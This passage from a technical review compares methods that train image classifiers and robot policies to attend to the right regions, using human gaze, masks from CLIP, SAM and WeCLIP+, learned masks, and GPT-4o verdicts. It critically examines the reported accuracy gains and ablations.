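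Half of the attempts involved changes such as moved objects or new distractors. Gaze helped about equally with these changes (10 points) and without them (11 points). If it had helped mainly by keeping the policy from relying on shortcuts, the gain should have been larger with the changes.

In LIBERO-Spatial, a simulated test in which the robot has to find a bowl from a description of its location, using human gaze raised the success rate from 57.9% to 69.6%. The gaze came from people who watched the demonstrations rather than steering the robot. The success rate rose for all ten locations, but the paper doesn't give the number of simulated attempts, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

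Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, report much higher figures on the same test, 85.9% without gaze and 95.5% with it. They used an earlier model and several camera views. For the main experiment, they predicted gaze with a network trained on videos of people handling objects, rather than recording it. When they blanked out one camera, success without gaze fell to 56.3%, close to the 57.9% in GazeAct's single-view test, so a second camera apparently helped far more than gaze did.

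Their averages come from three training runs, and GazeAct's confidence intervals are no substitute for repeated runs. But more than half of the gain comes from one of the ten locations, "next to plate", where success rose from 50% to 100%. Success didn't change at four locations, and the policy with gaze did worse at two. Their tests on a real robot covered only three tasks, with gains of 8 to 12 points. Percentages such as 6% suggest about 50 attempts per task, too few to distinguish 32% from 44% reliably.

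Neither study shows that gaze can replace demonstrations. Pani and Yang report that gaze helps early in training, with 70.2% success after 20,000 steps against 62.6% without it, but both policies had the same demonstrations by then. A study would have to vary the number of demonstrations, as Boyd and colleagues varied the number of faces, to measure how many, if any, gaze can replace.

### Uniform, central and predicted gaze

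Both studies replaced the gaze target with something less informative. The first column of results gives average success on six of GazeAct's real tasks, and the second gives Pani and Yang's results on LIBERO-Spatial.

| Target for the model's attention | GazeAct, six real tasks | Pani and Yang, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5% | 85.9% |
| All patches equally | 49.5% | 57.1% |
| Middle of the picture | 55.5% | – |
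| Gaze predicted from single pictures | – | 86.3% |
| Gaze predicted from video | 67.2% | 95.5% |
| Video predictor, further trained on human gaze | – | 94.8% |
| Recorded human gaze | 73.5% | – |

The uniform target hurt performance, so the penalty doesn't help regardless of its content here, as it did with HINT and SCR. But the uniform target is an easy control to beat, because attending to everything equally is a poor way to pick up a cup. A target in the middle of the image is a fairer comparison, and recorded gaze beat it by 18 points. Gaze from a different moment or demonstration would be fairer still. Even the uniform target raised success at "next to plate" from 50% to 70.7%, so part of the large gain there may not have come from gaze.

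The result also depends heavily on λ. In GazeAct, success on the six tasks was 73.5% with λ = 0.001, 58.0% with 0.01 and 38.0% with 10. Raising λ tenfold from 0.001 therefore removed the whole benefit, whereas Ross and colleagues had found that a tenfold error hardly mattered on their data. If these six tasks were also used to choose λ, their average gain of 14 points is somewhat optimistic. The average gain on the other twelve tasks was 8.8 points.

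Pani and Yang confirmed that the attention had moved. The ten patches with the most attention contained 19% of the predicted gaze before the penalty and 51% after it. The loss directly trains this agreement, so the success rates are better evidence that the policy had changed. They also tried keeping the pictures sharp around the predicted gaze and reducing detail elsewhere, but success fell to 78.5%, compared with 85.9% for the policy without gaze. They suspect that the robot needs to see its surroundings, such as the edge of the table, to judge positions. People use peripheral vision for that, which an eye tracker doesn't record.

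In GazeAct, predicted gaze accounted for 7.7 of the 14 points gained on the six tasks, so more than half of the gain required no eye tracker in the robot laboratory. In the simulation, training the predictor further on human gaze recorded for the purpose didn't improve the policy.

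## Maps supplied by other models instead of people

Like the robot policies that learned from predicted gaze, several recent image classifiers train on maps from another model instead of a person, mainly to save labour. Someone would have to draw a mask for each of the 4,795 training pictures in Waterbirds, and a doctor would have to draw the masks for X-rays. A vision-language model, which learns from pictures paired with text, can highlight the bird in every picture after someone types the word "bird". Segmentation models such as Segment Anything (SAM) can outline objects without training on the task.

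The drawback is that the target is now another model's prediction of what people would mark, and its mistakes are likely to follow a pattern. A tired annotator might draw one bad outline, but a model that associates boats with water could highlight the water in every picture of a boat. The penalty would then train the classifier to rely on water, a shortcut it was meant to remove.

### From a text prompt to a training target

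Yang (2026), in *Vision-Language Guided Evidence Alignment for Robust Classification*, describes a method called Right for the Right Regions (R4RR):

1. A person writes a word for the object and a list of words for likely backgrounds. For Waterbirds, the object word is "bird" and the list covers water, shoreline and vegetation.
2. A system called WeCLIP+ turns these words into a map for each training picture. It computes a Grad-CAM map in CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, and refines it with features from DINO, a network that learned from pictures without labels.
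3. The classifier trains on labels alone for a number of epochs.
4. Training continues with an explanation penalty that compares the classifier's class activation map with the WeCLIP+ map.

Let $T_j$ be the WeCLIP+ map at cell $j$, scaled so that all cells add up to 1. Let $A_j$ be the class activation map for the correct class, without its negative values and scaled to run from 0 to 1. R4RR turns $A$ into a distribution $S$ and penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $T$ and $S$:

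$$L=L_{\text{label}}+\lambda\sum_j T_j\log\frac{T_j}{S_j},\qquad S_j=\frac{e^{A_j}}{\sum_k e^{A_k}}$$

Suppose a map has four cells and the object fills the first two, so $T$ is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). A class activation map of (4, 2, 2, 0) scales to (1, 0.5, 0.5, 0). The exponentials of these values are 2.72, 1.65, 1.65 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 7.02, gives $S$ as (0.387, 0.235, 0.235, 0.143). The divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.387) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.235), or 0.51. The table compares this map with others.

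| Class activation map | Where the attribution is | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 0, 0 | evenly on the object | 0.31 |
| 4, 4, 2, 0 | evenly on the object, some on the background | 0.40 |
| 4, 2, 0, 0 | unevenly on the object | 0.41 |
| 4, 2, 2, 0 | unevenly on the object, some on the background | 0.51 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | one spot on the object | 0.55 |
| 0, 0, 4, 4 | background only | 1.31 |

Even the perfect map has a divergence of 0.31, because $A$ only runs from 0 to 1, so $S$ can't give one cell more than 2.72 times the share of another. A single bright spot on the object scores worse than a map with a quarter of its attribution on the background. Like the L1 loss that Rao and colleagues tested on boxes, the penalty rewards the network for covering the whole marked region, so it also rewards covering any background that WeCLIP+ marks by mistake.

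### Digits, birds and red meat

Yang compared R4RR with several other methods, including GALS and AFR. GALS, the earlier language-guided method of Petryk and colleagues, also takes its maps from a vision-language model but usually applies them to the input gradient, as the RRR loss does. AFR uses no maps and retrains the last layer of a trained network, giving more weight to the pictures that the network predicts poorly. The table gives average accuracy over the groups, then worst-group accuracy, for five runs. The groups are the ten digits in Decoy MNIST, the four combinations of bird and background in Waterbirds, and the five classes in RedMeat, a set of restaurant dishes such as pork chop and prime rib.

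| Data set | Labels only | GALS | AFR | R4RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 45.9% / 0.0% | 73.2% / 26.9% | 44.6% / 0.0% | 96.6% / 95.8% |
| Waterbirds-100 | 70.2% / 40.3% | 79.9% / 57.2% | 69.6% / 38.4% | 89.1% / 84.8% |
| Standard Waterbirds | 87.1% / 71.2% | 89.1% / 76.0% | 91.9% / 90.4% | 90.2% / 87.1% |
| RedMeat | 67.3% / 48.0% | 71.9% / 57.0% | 60.7% / 58.2% | 73.2% / 60.9% |

R4RR has its largest advantage when the shortcut holds in every training picture. On standard Waterbirds, where 5% of the training pictures break the link between bird and background, AFR, which uses no maps, does better than R4RR. On RedMeat, R4RR's lead over AFR in worst-group accuracy is smaller than the variation between runs. A simple classifier on CLIP's features has higher average accuracy there (76.6%) but lower worst-group accuracy (54.0%).

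The 84.8% on Waterbirds-100 isn't directly comparable with the 56.1% that Rao and colleagues reached with boxes. Yang tuned every method on validation pictures that show each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds, while Rao and colleagues removed the unusual combinations from theirs. Decoy MNIST is a stricter test in this respect, because Yang reused the settings from Waterbirds-100 and used pictures that still had the shortcut to choose when to stop training.

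The prompts for Decoy MNIST, however, contain a good deal of human knowledge. The list of background words includes "corner" and "patch", so someone had already noticed the grey squares. With R4RR, nobody has to draw the shortcut by hand, but a person still has to find it first.

Without further training, CLIP is a poor classifier on these tasks. Its worst-group accuracy is 43.8% on Waterbirds-100, 5.6% on RedMeat and zero on Decoy MNIST. Its maps can still help because they only have to locate a bird, which is easier than telling a landbird from a waterbird. This advantage would disappear in a task where finding the relevant part of the image is as hard as classifying the image, such as detecting an early tumour.

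### Better maps or better training?

R4RR differs from GALS in both its maps and its training method, so Yang tested each change separately. On Waterbirds-100, worst-group accuracy was only 40.9% with the new maps and the old training method, but 76.2% or 72.6% with the old maps and the new training method, depending on which version of CLIP produced the maps. Most of the improvement on this dataset therefore came from the training method. On RedMeat, the new training method with the old maps reached at most 52.3%, while the old method with the new maps reached 57.4%.

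The order of the two objectives also mattered. On Waterbirds-100, worst-group accuracy was 84.8% when training on labels came first, 63.4% when both objectives applied from the start, and 44.6% when alignment came first. This is surprising because training on labels alone gives the network time to learn the background before the alignment penalty begins. Yang's explanation is that the network first needs useful features, which the penalty can then steer towards the bird.

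To test how much errors in the maps matter, Yang inverted 15% of the maps so that they marked the background instead of the object. Worst-group accuracy fell by less than a point on Waterbirds-100 and Decoy MNIST, and by 1.5 points on RedMeat. R4RR evidently tolerates scattered errors, but this test provides little evidence about errors that affect every picture in the same way. Yang also ran no control with all the maps shuffled or random, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from the maps' content.

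R4RR grew out of a smaller study, *Learning to Look* (Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi, 2025), which also used WeCLIP+ maps. It began training with alignment alone and reversed the divergence, so the penalty fell mainly on attribution outside the target region. Accuracy on Decoy MNIST was 96.2%, compared with 52.8% for labels only and 99.0% for the RRR loss with exact masks. Replacing the exact masks with a model's maps therefore lowered accuracy by about 3 points, although the two results come from different training set-ups.

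On ColorMNIST, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels, the method reached 64.9% accuracy, about twice that of CDEP, the penalty of Rieger and colleagues. For this data set, Yang and colleagues reduced each map to a thin band along the digit's outline. The band still contains the misleading colour, but a network trained to respond most strongly at edges may learn filters for edges, which carry information about shape. If so, the gain depended on a person choosing the outline because they knew shape was the right cue.

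### Eighteen classification settings and four games

*CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest comparison of model-made maps with careful masks. It covers six networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, trained on three data sets that come with segmentation masks: breast ultrasound scans, 37 breeds of cats and dogs, and 102 kinds of flower. The penalty in its loss is $\lambda(\beta-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the average of the Grad-CAM map, scaled from 0 to 1, inside the mask and $\beta$ is the average outside. On the four-cell maps above, $\beta-\alpha$ is −1 for the perfect map and −0.5 for both the single spot and the map (4, 2, 2, 0), so this loss also rewards covering the whole object.

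Hundal and colleagues compared networks trained with the masks to networks trained on labels alone and to networks guided by CLIP's maps. They repeated each comparison on ten splits of the data and used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the paired differences consistently favoured one side. To measure faithfulness, they recorded the network's confidence as they removed or restored pixels in order of attribution, much as Akter and colleagues did. The overlaps and accuracies in the table are averages over the 18 settings.

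| Measure | Masks vs labels only | Masks vs CLIP maps |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the mask (IoU) | 61% vs 7% | 61% vs 5% |
| Area under the removal curve (lower is better) | 13.6% lower | 39% lower |
| Area under the restoration curve (higher is better) | 6.4% higher | 35.3% higher |
| Accuracy | 3.1 points higher | 1.1 points higher |
| Settings with higher accuracy | 16 of 18 | 9 of 18 |

The improvement in overlap was statistically significant in every setting. Overlap is the measure closest to what the loss trains, so a change of more than 50 points shows that the loss worked as designed. Faithfulness also improved, but by much less over training on labels alone than over training on CLIP's maps. This suggests that training on CLIP's maps made the networks' own maps less faithful than training on labels alone, though the figures come from separate runs.

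Accuracy rose significantly in most settings compared with training on labels alone, but the gains varied by network and data set. A vision transformer gained 12.0 points on the ultrasound scans, where its accuracy without masks varied by 10.7 points between splits. On dogs and cats, the same network lost 2.6 points. MaxViT, the most accurate network on all three data sets, never gained or lost more than 0.6 points. All the test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures, so the study doesn't show whether the masks would help under distribution shift.

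The networks guided by CLIP's maps were about 1.9 points more accurate than those trained on labels alone, although their attribution overlapped with the objects no more. Maps that Hundal and colleagues describe as fragmented and often wrong were therefore enough to produce more than half of the accuracy gain. Similarly, in the visual question answering results with random maps, the penalty helped regardless of what the maps marked. A random-map control would have shown whether the maps' content mattered here. Hundal and colleagues conclude that supervising attention mainly improves the attention itself, while gains in task performance are more modest and depend on the setting.

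Their experiments with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, gave similar results. They trained programs to play four scenarios of the shooting game Doom, five times with masks and five times without. There is no correct action to explain in this case, so they computed Grad-CAM for the network's estimate of its future score. Training with masks significantly improved the overlap between the Grad-CAM maps and relevant objects. The average score was also higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

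### Penalising only the strongest evidence

If the mask is a rough guess, it may be safer not to make the network rely on the whole masked area. In *Where Not to Learn*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a penalty that stays at zero as long as the most influential parts of the picture overlap with the mask. To find these parts, they divide the picture into 50 regions and select up to ten, one at a time, that best support the network's answer. The penalty lowers the influence of the first region if it lies outside the mask, and limits how much later regions outside the mask can add. They apply it at every tenth training step, and only to pictures that the network already classifies correctly and with confidence.

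They tested this with human masks on pictures from COCO and ImageNet, using three networks on each. Accuracy was on average 3.0 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, with gains from 0.1 to 5.4. The RRR loss raised accuracy by 0.4 points and a Grad-CAM penalty by 0.9. The share of pictures in which the strongest evidence lay on the object rose in all six cases, but Chen and colleagues measured this with the attribution method that their loss trains, which favours their method over the others. Their method is also slow, taking nearly 8 minutes for an epoch with CLIP on the COCO pictures instead of 43 seconds.

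The same study trained a model that operates a phone from images of its screen, using a box around the correct button as the mask. Successful clicks rose from 84.6% to 89.2%. These percentages fit a test of 65 tasks, in which case the improvement is three more successful clicks.

### A network that hardly responds

Whether a penalty can change the map at all depends on the combination of map and network. In *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization*, Rezvani Boroujeni, Saraf and colleagues (2026) trained four convolutional networks to detect damaged bottles. The data set included masks of the defects, which researchers normally use only for evaluation. The penalty compared each mask with the average activity of all channels in the last convolutional layer. In half of the experiments, they added 60 generated pictures of damaged bottles, which had no masks and contributed only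 to the label loss.

The table gives the chance that a defective pixel scores higher than a normal one on new pictures, averaged over five runs. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Network | Real pictures: labels only → with masks | With generated pictures: labels only → with masks |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.552 → 0.582 | 0.531 → 0.627 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.563 → 0.585 | 0.562 → 0.588 |
| ResNet50 | 0.464 → 0.550 | 0.454 → 0.509 |
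| ConvNeXt-T | 0.680 → 0.645 | 0.629 → 0.503 |

Four of the six improvements were statistically significant, without correction for the number of tests. The apparent declines in ConvNeXt-T were not significant, because its scores varied greatly between runs. The penalty left this network almost unchanged. Its classification results were the same to three decimal places with and without the penalty, and its Grad-CAM score on real pictures was 0.877 both times.

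Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues suspect that the layer they used is the cause. In the other three networks, the last convolution mixes the channels, and the average over channels shows where something is happening. In ConvNeXt-T, it filters each channel separately, so the average may be almost flat, which would give training almost no spatial signal. They didn't check this directly, but the results of Hundal and colleagues suggest that the architecture itself isn't the obstacle. With a penalty on Grad-CAM, which weights the channels by their relevance to the class, overlap for the same type of network rose from about 3% to between 36% and 71%.

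None of the four networks classified bottles significantly better or worse with masks. The study could easily have missed a small effect, because it had only 63 real damaged bottles, and only 9 to 12 of these were available to test localisation in each run. A method that learns only from undamaged bottles scored 0.983 at locating the defect, far better than any of the classifiers.

### Masks learned together with the classifier

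SAM outlines objects but doesn't identify which of them matter for the label. In one example from *From Attribution to Action*, by Hong, Chen and colleagues, its mask covers the surroundings and misses the dogs. Their method, ALIGN, presented in 2026, therefore trains a small second network to produce the masks. This masker is trained to find a compact, smooth region that is enough for the classifier to recognise the class, while the rest of the image alone is not. Training alternates between the two networks, first adapting the masker to the classifier and then moving the classifier's Grad-CAM map towards the mask.

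The masker is trained without examples of what people would mark, so it cannot distinguish a shortcut from the object. If every waterbird in the training pictures appears on water, a mask of the water meets the masker's objective as well as a mask of the bird. ALIGN therefore depends on training pictures varied enough for the object to predict the label better than a shortcut does.

Hong and colleagues used two image collections designed to study distribution shift. VLCS combines four sets of photographs with the same five classes, and Terra Incognita has pictures of animals from four locations. When training and test pictures came from the same set or location, ALIGN was more accurate than training on labels in six of eight cases, by 0.3 to 5.7 points. It was less accurate by 0.6 points on one set of photographs and by 3.9 points at one location.

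The paper tested transfer to a different set only on VLCS. ALIGN was the best of five methods in 8 of the 12 combinations of training and test set. In the other four, it did worse than training on labels alone, by up to 7.6 points. Its average gain over labels alone was 1.3 points. With ALIGN, a network trained on LabelMe photographs gained 5 to 7 points on each of the other three sets, while one trained on SUN09 lost accuracy on two of the three. The paper does not report how much these results varied between runs, so they are weak support for its claim of consistent improvement under domain shift.

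An ablation with other masks is more informative. Hong and colleagues changed only the target for the map, using either SAM's masks or the brightness of each pixel. The table gives average accuracy over the eight sets.

| Target for the map | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.8% |
| SAM masks | 82.1% |
| Pixel brightness | 82.4% |
| Learned masks | 84.2% |

SAM's masks lowered accuracy in six of the eight sets compared with no target, although the paper's text describes both the SAM and brightness targets as improvements. SAM's masks also did worse than pixel brightness in six sets. Segmentation masks produced without regard to the task can therefore be no better than an almost meaningless map, at least with this loss. The learned masks helped, even though people didn't find them much better than SAM's. In pairwise comparisons, four volunteers preferred the learned masks 149 times and SAM's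 115 times.

### Experts write the rule and a language model applies it

*LVLM-Aided Alignment* keeps a person in charge of what counts as relevant. Instead of marking pictures, an expert describes in words how to recognise each class. The method in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* then works as follows:

1. Select the training pictures on which the classifier is most certain, since shortcuts tend to make the task easy.
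2. Compute an attribution map for each picture and group the areas of strong positive attribution into clusters.
3. Show the picture, the clusters and the expert's description to GPT-4o, which assesses in writing whether each cluster covers something relevant.
4. Use GPT-4o again to turn each assessment into a yes or no, guided by examples that a person has judged.
5. Retrain the classifier with the RRR loss, penalising its gradient in the irrelevant clusters.

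Here GPT-4o only has to judge areas that the classifier already uses, not draw its own. An expert can read its reasons and correct them.

The study compared this with direct annotation on Decoy MNIST, using 256 pictures for the correction. With a suitable λ, both the accuracy and the share of attribution outside the grey square came close to those obtained with exact masks. Decoy MNIST is an easy case for a language model, because a grey square in the corner is obviously not part of a digit. The study has no results with expert-drawn masks on medical pictures, so it is unknown how much performance would be lost by replacing them there.

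The medical tests used skin lesions with coloured patches and X-rays of knees. The researchers had added a letter tag as a shortcut to half of the healthy knees in the training set, but to only 2.5% of the arthritic ones. Worst-group accuracy rose significantly on both data sets without a loss of overall accuracy. Discarding pictures until the groups were the same size helped the worst group of knees even more, but it lowered overall accuracy considerably and requires every picture to be labelled as tagged or untagged.

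The choice of language model affected the result on knees. Verdict accuracy is the share of clusters marked as irrelevant that contained part of a tag.

| Language model | Verdict accuracy | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

Gains were larger when the verdicts were more accurate, which suggests that the content of the verdicts matters. But GPT-4o-mini was wrong more often than right and still produced almost half of the gain, so some of the gain may come from the additional training with a penalty. Repeating the training with random verdicts on the same clusters would show how much.

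On the skin pictures, GPT-4o usually rejected every cluster that didn't cover the lesion, whether or not it contained a patch. Rejecting all of these clusters could also remove shortcuts that nobody has listed, such as the dark corners that Friedrich and colleagues' networks could still use. On the knee images, GPT-4o couldn't identify which part of the joint was relevant and rejected only the tags, so a network that relied on the wrong part of the bone would have gone uncorrected.

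Eighteen people with a background in data science and some knowledge of medical images agreed with GPT-4o's choice of clusters in 88% of cases. In 86% of cases, they found that the classifier's maps matched their expectations better after the correction. Neither result tests the hardest part of the expert's task, writing the description. Doctors often learn to recognise a disease from experience, and the study acknowledges that they may struggle to put what they look for into words.
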